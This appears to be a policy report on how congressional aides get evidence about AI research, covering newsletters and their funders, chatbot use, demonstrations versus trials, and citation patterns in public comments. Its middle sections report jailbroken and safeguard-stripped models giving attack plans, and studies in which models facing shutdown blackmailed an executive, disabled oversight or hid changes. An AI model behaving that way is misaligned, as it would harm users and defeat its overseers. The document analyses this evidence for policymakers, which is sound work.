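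The choice of source depends heavily on the deadline. *Washington's Media Maze*, a spring 2011 column in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an earlier edition of the same survey. When respondents needed information within two hours, they overwhelmingly chose major news sites and a web search, and about 10 per cent mentioned an academic expert. When they had a couple of days, about 65 per cent named think tanks and academic experts. These figures cover all respondents, including federal officials and lobbyists, but there is little reason to think congressional aides have more time than the rest.

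None of the newer public figures cover AI research. A later edition, National Journal's *Washington in the Information Age* (2022), costs $3,750. The public affairs firm Avoq (2024) found that fewer policy insiders were reading newsletters every day, continuing a five-year decline. In Avoq's *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026), Republicans read newsletters significantly more than other news sources, while Democrats preferred news sites. In a poll of 400 insiders by another firm, DCI, with Victory Phones, 53 per cent thought social media now shaped policy more than traditional media did, though only 9 per cent trusted it most (Beecher Local, *Washington insiders*, 2026).

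Avoq and DCI sell advice on how to reach "insiders", who can include lobbyists as well as aides. A newsletter's subscriber list isn't good evidence of what staff read either. Most Americans who get news from email newsletters leave most of them unread, according to Pew Research Center's *Email newsletters as a source of news* (2026).

In a survey of congressional aides relayed by HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI*, 86 per cent chose government over private industry as the first place to turn for regulating AI. Pollsters could easily add a question about where aides get their information on AI research.

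### Chatbots as a substitute for the article

Some staff now ask a chatbot instead of reading news articles. The research firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27 per cent said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that this puts AI on a par with experts and web searches. Yet only 4 per cent of DCI's insiders had high confidence in the accuracy of news and policy information from AI.

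The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. One aide's subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing. Another aide pasted Claude's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. Staff know that chatbots occasionally make up bills.

If an aide asks Claude to summarize the criticism of an Anthropic report, she is using the company's product to judge its research. The answer may be fair, but she can't tell which articles or papers it draws on unless she asks. Representative Mark Alford of Missouri told NOTUS in *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant* that he tells Grok, xAI's chatbot, to cite its sources, though he would still have to open them.

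### Who writes the newsletters

The outlets differ in who pays for them, what their writers want and how easily readers can find the research being summarized.

| Outlet | Writer | Who pays | Interest | Links to the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico Pro, Axios Pro, Punchbowl News | Staff reporters | Subscribers and, for some products, advertisers | News that insiders will pay to get early | Uneven |
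| AI Safety Newsletter | Center for AI Safety | Mainly philanthropic donors | Wants stricter AI rules and does its own research | Usually |
| Import AI | Jack Clark | Free to readers | Clark co-founded Anthropic and works there | Usually, item by item |
| Transformer | Shakeel Hashim and other journalists | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Its main funder worries about catastrophic AI risk | Usually |
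| Don't Worry About the Vase | Zvi Mowshowitz | Readers | Believes AI could well kill everyone | Usually, with long quotations |
| Developers' own posts | Company staff | The company | Sales, reputation and favourable rules | To the company's own papers and system cards |

Subscription services mostly cover the politics of AI, such as who is drafting a bill and who opposes it, and mention research when it affects those politics. The free part of Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* reports that most lawmakers want Congress to take the lead, a finding from the outlet's own survey of senior staff, but only subscribers can read the rest. A paywall makes mistakes harder to catch, because a scientist who doesn't subscribe may never see how a reporter described her paper.

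Specialist newsletters cover the research itself better than the trade press does. Their writers read the papers and usually link to them, so an aide can check a summary in a few minutes. But the links only help her check what the writer chose to include. If a newsletter covered ten alarming experiments and ignored ten reassuring ones, she would get the wrong impression even if every summary were accurate.

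The clearest case is Import AI, in which Clark summarizes new papers and explains why he thinks they matter. He started it in 2016, about five years before he helped found Anthropic, so he didn't create it to promote the company. He knows the field well and covers research from many other laboratories. But he now has a financial and professional interest in how legislators understand the papers he picks, even if he never thinks about it while writing.

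Readers could test for a slant by listing the papers that researchers discussed most in a given year, then checking which ones Clark covered and whether the ones he left out would have embarrassed Anthropic or weakened its case for export controls. Until someone does this, an aide can sensibly treat Import AI as a well-informed reading list from an interested party. Clark also speaks to legislators directly, and met members of the House Homeland Security Committee in March. An aide who reads a point in his newsletter and then hears it from him at a briefing should count both as a single source.

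Staff can learn of a finding soonest from the developer's own posts, which contain details that news stories leave out, but the company decides what to publish. These posts probably reach many staff directly. In National Journal's 2017 survey, 72 per cent of Capitol Hill respondents who used social media for work said they would be likely to follow an organisation that released research of interest to their member of Congress.

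### The argument over who pays for AI journalism

Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that also pays reporters to cover AI at other outlets. On its ethics page, the newsletter names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as its main funder and promises to tell readers when it reports on its funders. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes the page.

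Tarbell fellows train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review. Manifund's database entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about $26 million in grants to the centre since 2022, 89 per cent of it from Coefficient Giving. Freedom Bunker cites a much lower figure for Coefficient Giving, just over $4.7 million, from an August 2026 Fox News report. The two counts may cover different periods.

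In late 2025 OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a story on its legal threats against non-profits that had criticized it. Tani (*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, 2025) reports that OpenAI objected to who had paid for the story, not to the reporting. Tarbell had paid the reporter, and one of Tarbell's donors was the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned. NBC then added a disclosure. The institute's $150,000 is less than 1 per cent of the money in Manifund's database, but readers should have known about it from the start.

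Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and that OpenAI was attacking the reporting instead of answering it. Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. People at the host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Tani credits the fellows with scoops, including some positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic. He still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an outside group with an ideological point of view.

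The critics' best argument is that a newsroom losing reporters on other subjects while a donor pays for one on AI will publish relatively more about AI, even if every article is fair and no one interferes with a story. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points out that NBC announced major layoffs a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. Tarbell's class grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026) reports that Tarbell has since promised newsrooms and other reporting projects $10 million by the end of 2027. NPR's AI podcast *Machine Gods* gets $480,000 of this.

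Freedom Bunker relays a stronger accusation, that the money serves Anthropic because Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in the company early. It offers little evidence for this and concedes that no grant record connects any money to a particular article. Moskovitz and his wife have moved their stake into a non-profit, and he has publicly urged Anthropic and its rivals to slow down.

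Even people who share the funders' worries disagree about whether the money is well spent. Mowshowitz, who reviewed Tarbell for potential donors, wasn't sure that AI journalism needed more investment, though he said he would be fine with giving Tarbell more. The newsletter Understanding AI's publisher announced in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* that subscriptions would now pay for a reporter whom Tarbell had supported.

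AI developers fund newsrooms too. OpenAI and Microsoft backed a $10 million programme for big-city newspapers in 2024, and OpenAI had started a $5 million partnership for local news the year before, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024). These programmes help newspapers use AI, for example to sell advertising, and don't pay for reporting on AI. But a newspaper that relies on OpenAI's money might hesitate to offend the company, so disclosing the funding in its stories about OpenAI would be just as useful as the disclosure OpenAI wanted from NBC.

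A fair test would compare stories by Tarbell fellows with their colleagues' stories on the same events. An aide can't run that study, but she can check whether a story is about one of the reporter's funders, and read outlets that don't all depend on the same donor.

### Several articles from one aide

Different outlets can also share a source. Axios reported on briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff in April 2026. A committee aide supplied the day, the classified setting and the topics. Both companies confirmed that they had briefed congressional staff that week, and OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House. Axios therefore had three sources confirming that briefings took place, but it relied mainly on the aide for what was discussed.

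Anews, a Turkish news site, then rewrote the story, crediting Axios and adding no reporting. It kept the aide's account but dropped both companies' statements, so its readers saw neither the confirmation nor the news that OpenAI had briefed other committees.

Suppose an aide in another office searches for the briefings and finds the Axios story and four rewrites of it. If the committee aide gets such details wrong one time in ten, all five articles will be wrong one time in ten. Independent accounts from two people who were in the room would be much better evidence, because both would be wrong only about one time in a hundred.

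A reader can usually spot a story rewritten from another outlet's reporting. It contains phrases such as "Axios reported" or "told Axios", repeats the original quotations, describes the anonymous source in the same way and names nobody new. Slightly different wording doesn't prove that a second reporter was there. For example, Anews added the word "be" to a remark by Representative August Pfluger that Axios had quoted without it.

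Reprints are easier to recognise. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article on chatbots is a Washington Post story, and Beecher Local's article on the DCI survey came from the Center Square, a news service. In *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, Abu-Fadel (2026) credits Tani's outlet, Semafor, for news of the podcast grant. The link to Semafor includes a tag naming ChatGPT, so a chatbot probably helped find the story.

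A headline can also change a finding. One headline about Avoq's 2026 survey reports that 96 per cent of policy insiders use AI "daily", but the text below it reports only that they use it "personally or professionally". Penta's survey found that six in ten policymakers used AI every day.

The aide should follow the credits and links back until she reaches an account by someone who saw the event or did the research. For a story about an experiment, that is usually a paper or company report she can open, but for the April briefings it is an anonymous aide's description of a classified meeting.

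## Do single striking experiments outweigh aggregate evidence?

A memorable experiment spreads through briefings, newsletters and headlines more easily than a table of results. On AI risk, legislators have heard about a chatbot that explained how to kidnap a member of Congress, a box of test tubes a biochemist carried to the White House, and a model that blackmailed a fictional executive. Aggregate evidence, pooled from many trials, models or studies, takes longer to produce and is often less alarming. The best example on AI and biology is a randomized trial of 153 novices, which found no clear benefit from AI.

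### The demonstration of 22 April

On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed-door session where members could question AI models that had no safeguards. Sam Hunter and Joel Elson led the session. Both are researchers at the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security funds. Students helped members type in their own requests (NCITE, 2026).

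Mainstream chatbots normally refuse to help with violence. Users can sometimes get around this with a cleverly worded prompt, which researchers call jailbreaking. Others alter the model itself so it stops refusing, and NCITE calls the result an "abliterated" model.

*House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress. In under three seconds, it suggested where to look for the victim and the best places for the kidnapping. Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, said the models had also answered when asked how to make a nuclear bomb. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how easily anyone could get most of the tools.

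Of these three reactions, Ogles's is the easiest to defend. The session showed that unrestricted models exist and will answer violent requests. But the presenters concealed the models' names, and the public accounts don't explain how the safeguards were removed, so an outside expert couldn't repeat the session with the same models.

The members also had no way to tell whether the answers were correct or useful. A fluent answer about a nuclear bomb might be wrong, and someone with a correct one would still need enriched uranium. Much of the information Garbarino got from the model may have been on public websites.

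In a comparison NCITE gave reporters, its researchers asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on the celebration of America's 250th anniversary in Washington. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. This shows that the models differ in their willingness to answer, but not how much the abliterated one would help an attacker who could also use a search engine.

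It is also unclear what Congress could do about such models. August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, said AI was supposed to have guardrails. A law could require them on ChatGPT and Claude, which already have some, but it wouldn't change the altered models that anyone can download and run privately. NCITE (2026) counted more than 5,000 abliterated models by September, up from none in 2023. That count may be more useful to a legislator than any of the answers on the screen.

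The committee invited the centre back for an all-day exhibition on 1 September. Three staffers sat at a laptop, and one of them got a plan for a terrorist attack from a chatbot, then asked, "Should I do this?" The chatbot replied, "Yes, you should." One of the three, who worked for a Louisiana member, called it "a real wake-up call". This was one answer from one model, and chatbots often answer the same question differently when asked again.

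Pedro Allende, the department's under secretary for science and technology, said that typing in a request and seeing the result was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson", compared with a paper briefing. His department pays for NCITE, but his claim is plausible, since Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska hadn't known that abliterated models existed until the centre showed him one. CivAI, which builds AI demonstrations and has given more than 100 briefings, goes further. It calls this kind of evidence "incontrovertible" because people can try it themselves, but they can only be sure that the model produced the words.

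### Do stories persuade better than statistics?

Psychologists have often compared the influence of anecdotes and statistics, with mixed results. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling et al., 2020) pooled the studies from 61 papers. Statistics had more influence when people were not emotionally involved, while anecdotes had more when the subject was a severe threat, the reader's health or something else that affected the reader personally. A demonstration that shows members of Congress a plan to kidnap one of them is both highly threatening and highly personal.

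Most such experiments test students or the general public. In 2011 Brownson and colleagues ran one closer to a real briefing, reported in *Communicating Evidence-Based Information on Cancer Prevention to State-Level Policy Makers*. They gave nearly 300 state legislators, aides and officials one of four briefs on breast cancer screening. Two focused on data and two on a personal story, with one of each pair using statewide figures and the other local figures. Legislators were most likely to say they would use the data brief with statewide figures, while aides preferred the story brief with statewide figures.

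So we shouldn't assume that legislators only want stories. But cancer screening was a familiar subject with decades of data, and participants reported what they would use, which may differ from what would change their minds. The story briefs also contained figures, so the experiment tested whether to emphasise stories or figures. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with briefings on AI risk.

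### The test tubes

In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box into a secure building next to the White House, according to Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*. He was there to brief officials on how AI could help people make dangerous viruses. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had provided the recipe.

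The published accounts disagree about which chatbot was used. Chemjobber (2024), in *Biological weapons from AI?*, quotes Bloomberg's report, which says that Anthropic's Claude suggested the pathogen and gave tips on buying the materials, that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, bought the DNA, and that Casagrande assembled the box. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Esvelt asked ChatGPT for the instructions and packed the box himself, and a colleague took it to the meeting. Both accounts could be partly right, since the two men worked together and may have used both chatbots. But an official who wants to know whose safeguards failed would reach a different conclusion from each account. Neither account gives the prompts or the number of attempts.

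The box showed that it was possible to buy the parts of a dangerous pathogen. It was weaker evidence about what a chatbot adds, because the buyer was an expert who could tell good instructions from bad ones. A supplier also has more reason to trust an MIT professor than an unknown customer. In a stricter test, an untrained person would have followed the chatbot's advice and tried to place the order.

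The box may be better evidence for checking DNA orders than for restricting chatbots. If a supplier will sell the parts, checking the order would help whether the buyer got the list from Claude or from a library. But AI complicates these checks. The New York Times describes a 2025 paper in *Science* in which researchers used AI tools to produce thousands of variant sequences for dangerous agents that suppliers' screening software couldn't detect. The researchers also suggested a way to improve the software.

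On the blog Chemjobber, a chemist wrote that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak or a strawberry plant, since they also contain DNA. The comparison is unfair, because a strawberry doesn't contain the genes of a pandemic pathogen. The blogger's other objection, that university libraries are probably more useful to a would-be attacker than a chatbot, is harder to answer. It can't be settled with a box of test tubes, because that would require comparing people who have a chatbot with people who don't.

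Senators received much fuller evidence that December in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023). Casagrande explained that Anthropic had hired his biosecurity firm to test its models. His team wrote several dozen questions covering every step towards a biological weapon and asked each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question accurately at least once. Versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier did significantly worse, so he warned that the next year's models might truly help an attacker.

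He also reported a small comparison by the RAND Corporation, in which several teams planned a biological attack on paper. Teams with an AI model did significantly better on operational planning than teams with only the internet, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the science. Casagrande called this preliminary because there were few teams. He told the senators that no sufficiently large comparison had yet measured how much AI could help an attacker. Anyone who describes the box to a legislator should include that caveat.

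### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison from the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

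The participants worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic code. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

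Few people in either group finished, and the result was far from what anyone had predicted:

| Completed the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

With so few successes, the difference between the groups means very little. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical. The statistical range for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

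Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did at least slightly better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

To use more of this information, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 out of 100 novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 14 could do it with AI, but the true figure might be anywhere from 7 to 26. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

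The trial counts against the most alarming reading of the test tubes, that a chatbot can enable an untrained person to make a virus. The trial used models about two years newer than the one behind Casagrande's box, yet 73 of the 77 people using them failed to complete a simplified sequence of steps. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

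The trial doesn't refute the general warning, partly because it tested different things. The box concerned buying the materials, but the trial provided the materials and a laboratory. The April session was about planning attacks, which the trial didn't cover. The trial also tested only novices. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, told The New York Times that experienced attackers often struggle more with turning a virus into a weapon than with making it, and that some of the chatbots' logistical advice could help them.

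The trial is also out of date for judging newer models. Participants mostly used models that were current in June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, and say that novices will probably get better at using AI. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each had a representative on its advisory board, though neither had authority over the design. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, but it is easier to check than a demonstration. A legislator who quotes 5.2 and 6.6 per cent to prove that chatbots are harmless makes the same sort of mistake as one who relies only on the box.

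### The blackmail study

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* placed AI models from several developers in fictional workplaces and gave them a strong goal. In the best-known scenario, a model faced shutdown and learned from an email that an executive was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate, 96 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

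A blackmail rate of 96 per cent mostly measures how consistently a model behaved in one scenario that researchers had designed to tempt it, even though it resembles aggregate evidence. To estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary offices, researchers would need a sample of ordinary offices, just as a pollster needs to question many voters rather than ask one voter the same question 100 times.

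Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic later investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They concluded that the company's safety training had mostly used conversations with a user and included little practice in acting independently with software tools. In the unfamiliar setting, Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behave as AI characters often do in fiction. In a related test, it behaved worse when the researchers gave it a name other than Claude.

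The model was first trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced the average rate of misconduct on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well, although the conversations were nothing like the tests.

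Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone on this test. An advocate who tells a legislator in late 2026 that Claude blackmails people 96 per cent of the time is therefore describing an old model. But a perfect score doesn't prove that the problem is gone. Willison (2025) quotes Haiku 4.5's system card, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for these scenarios because the model often said it was being tested. The company did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

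Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had both trained on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can hide misconduct without removing much of it, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. The later models didn't train on those scenarios, so their clean scores are better evidence, although those models may have learned about the famous blackmail test from the internet. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic found other failures in simulated workplaces, such as agents that altered records or hid a code change.

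### What ape research has to do with it

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, July 2025), from a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, had already questioned this kind of research, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers and journalists were thrilled. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that mostly repeated a request for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

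Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that people don't want. They criticise researchers for relying on anecdotes, omitting control conditions and describing models in human terms. They also distinguish what a model can do (capability) from what it tends to do without instructions (propensity). A briefing that confuses the two can easily mislead readers.

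Their examples include the 2024 Apollo Research preprint that ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez uses when she briefs parliamentarians. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to improve public transport and added, "Make sure you achieve YOUR goal at all costs." The model then learned that its developers had a different goal, and sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to pursue its own. This capability is worrying, but the instruction probably affected the result.

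The ape comparison is limited because Terrace showed that Nim had never really done what the trainers claimed, whereas the blackmail messages existed and people only disagree about why the models wrote them. If Claude wrote them because it thought it was in a thriller, that is less sinister than a secret wish to survive, but an AI with access to a company's email could do just as much damage for either reason. Kutasov and colleagues also ran tests with different names and training data, which are the sort of controls that Summerfield's team wanted.

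Events since then have weakened the objection that such behaviour appears only in contrived stories. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test with some safeguards off, but the company was real and nobody had asked them to attack it. Summerfield and colleagues argued that the evidence in 2025 was too weak for strong claims about scheming in either direction, and they wanted better experiments because they took the risk seriously.

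### When one case is enough

One well-documented case can disprove a claim that something never happens. If a company told a senator that its model would never threaten a user, a single genuine transcript of a threat would refute the claim. The senator would only need to know whether the transcript was real, what instructions the model had received, and whether a person had steered it toward the threat.

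A single case can also reveal a rare danger that a larger study would miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts. A researcher who tests the model 100 times has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing this happen. Even if 1,000 tests produce no incidents, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 incidents in a million uses by customers. For a danger like that, it makes sense to investigate the first incident instead of waiting for a reliable average.

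A single case cannot establish how common a behaviour is, or how much worse things are than they would be without AI. Those questions matter most when a legislator is choosing between remedies or deciding how much to spend. Answering them requires repeated trials and a fair comparison, and even 153 people may be too few, as Hong and colleagues found.

Demonstrations could include at least a rough comparison. NCITE had seven laptop stations at its September exhibition. It could have used one for an ordinary search engine, let members enter the same questions, and had a counterterrorism expert explain which answers would have helped an attacker.

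## Do opposing sides cite different evidence?

Democrats and Republicans seldom cite the same papers in public documents, and companies, universities and campaigners rely on different kinds of sources. Researchers have compared them by counting citations in documents including comments to federal agencies, congressional hearings and think tank reports. Nobody can count the studies mentioned in closed-door briefings, because there are no transcripts.

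### Comments on AI rules

US federal agencies generally have to invite written public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before deciding. They also ask for comments on subjects they may regulate later. The unreviewed preprint *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments on 40 such proposals and requests about AI. The researchers collected 13,698 comments but dropped duplicate letters from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.

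They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to find the citations, whether links, footnotes or entries in a reference list. To test the model, they marked up about 100 comments by hand. It found roughly 90 per cent of the sentences that contained a citation, and about 82 per cent of the sentences it returned were correct. They then used simple rules to sort most of the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. For example, a link to a .gov address counted as a government document. For the remaining sources, they had Claude Opus 5 search the web and kept only the answers it was confident in. They checked a sample of these, and nearly all were right.

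A model also assigned most organisations to a type and was right in 84 per cent of test cases. Random mistakes would make the groups look more alike than they are.

The table gives the main results. The first column shows how many sources a typical member of each group would cite in a comment of average length, calculated from the team's statistical model. The other columns cover research articles only.

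| Commenter | Citations per comment | Share of cited research that was the group's own | Preprints among its own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 15.6% | 18.5% (5 of 27) |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.6% | 28.6% (2 of 7) |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 15.6% | 64.1% |

For the same length of text, the other four groups gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did, and only individuals gave fewer. The gap was widest for research articles. Universities cited them about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups cited them more than three times as often.

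Trade groups cited research about as rarely as companies did, but cited over three times as many legal sources and more than twice as many government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their trade groups divide the work between them. An official who read only the companies' comments would miss much of the industry's written case.

More than half of the citations were to websites, a category that includes news stories, blog posts and technical reports. A system card on a developer's own site would presumably count as a website, so companies may have offered more technical evidence than their few research citations suggest. But companies also cited fewer websites than civil society groups did, so this can't explain the whole gap between the two groups.

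Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies gain control of a regulator's decisions by overwhelming it with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments, but companies can also reach officials through lobbying, testimony and the press.

Tran and colleagues compare types of organisation, not supporters and opponents of a rule. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz would both count as businesses, even though they have disagreed about AI regulation. An earlier study of tobacco rules, which Tran and colleagues cite, did compare the two sides and found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that had not passed peer review or had conflicts of interest. A similar study of AI rules would answer the question more directly.

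### How common preprints are

Preprints made up 1,867 of the 4,451 research citations in the comments (41.9 per cent). Tran and colleagues recorded each paper's status on the day of the comment, so a paper that passed review a month later still counted as a preprint. The preprint share ranged from 26 per cent for trade groups to 51 per cent for civil society groups. Once the researchers allowed for the length of comments and the habits of individual organisations, no group differed reliably from any other. Officials therefore can't assume that only one side in an argument about AI uses reviewed research.

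The commenters cited 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5 per cent) later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. The rest didn't necessarily fail review, since many were recent and some researchers never submit their preprints to a journal.

Tran and colleagues write that their 41.9 per cent nearly matches a finding by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne that preprint citations in "AI policy documents" rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 40 per cent in 2024. They seem to have misunderstood the study. In an earlier version, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) counted academic papers and state that they did not examine official policy documents. They searched a database of journals for papers with the keywords "AI" and "policy", then calculated the share that cited at least one arXiv preprint. In 2024 that share was about 38 per cent in the United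 States and in Europe, and 42 per cent in South Korea, up from 3 per cent, 5 per cent and zero respectively in 2015.

The two percentages also measure different things. Suh and colleagues would count a paper that cites 49 journal articles and one preprint as a paper that cites preprints, but by the measure used for the comments, only 2 per cent of its citations go to preprints. The closeness of 40 and 41.9 per cent is a coincidence, so neither figure confirms the other.

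The search probably also picked up papers that have nothing to do with government. In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule a system follows to choose its next action, and researchers in that field often cite arXiv.

Even so, papers on AI and policy seem to cite preprints unusually often. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) reports that nearly one in five articles in long-established journals cited a preprint in 2021, the peak year. For the same year, Suh and colleagues found that 44 per cent of AI and policy papers in the United States and 31 per cent in Europe did so.

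### Commenters who cite themselves

About half of the comments from businesses cited at least one source the company had produced, such as a paper or web page. Other groups cited their own work about as often. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations.

Tran and colleagues write in one passage that businesses cite their own research most often, but their figures show that universities do. Businesses stand out for citing their own preprints, which had not passed peer review. These made up 75 of the 117 citations (64.1 per cent) that businesses made to their own research when addressing regulators.

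This doesn't mean companies are avoiding review. AI developers often release papers as preprints because journals are slow, and some of those papers would have passed peer review if submitted. The team offers the result only as a subject for further study. A handful of companies could account for most of the 117 citations, which would make the figure weak evidence about businesses in general.

The team identified self-citations by comparing the commenter's name and web address with those of the cited website or the employers of the paper's authors. Databases record authors' employers more completely for research articles than for websites and reports, so this method probably detects self-citations by universities more often than those by companies. The true rate of self-citation by businesses may therefore be higher than these figures.

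### What Democrats and Republicans cite

Furnas, LaPira and Wang compared the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents with those cited in 191,118 publications from 121 left- or right-leaning think tanks in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (April 2025). The documents date from 1995 to 2021 and cover every subject.

Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, the committee cited science an average of 196 more times over the next two-year Congress. This is better evidence that party control matters than a simple average, because it compares each committee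 with itself.

Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers were cited by both sides. Most papers appear in just one document, so overlap would be low even if party made no difference. Furnas and colleagues calculated that it would then be 12 to 13 per cent. Among papers with two or more citations, the parties in Congress shared 31 per cent, against an expected 59 per cent, and opposing think tanks shared 21 per cent, against an expected 51 per cent.

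The real overlap in Congress may be even smaller. Most of the hearing documents are transcripts and witnesses' written statements, and the study credited all of them to the party in control, although the minority party usually invites witnesses too. If a witness invited by Democrats cited a paper at a Republican-led hearing, the study counted it as a Republican citation.

Part of the gap arises because the parties care about different subjects. But when Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles, they found similarly little overlap. For example, two think tanks on opposite sides published reports on the minimum wage. The left-leaning think tank cited research on who gains from a higher wage, while the right-leaning one cited almost only research on jobs. The two reports cited 62 papers between them and had one in common.

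Both of those reports could be accurate. Similarly, a supporter of a frontier AI bill might cite experiments on deceptive models while an opponent cites studies of compliance costs. A legislator who checked every reference in one document would find nothing wrong but would not learn about the other subject. Congressional aides have described this strategic use of research in interviews, and it is visible in these documents.

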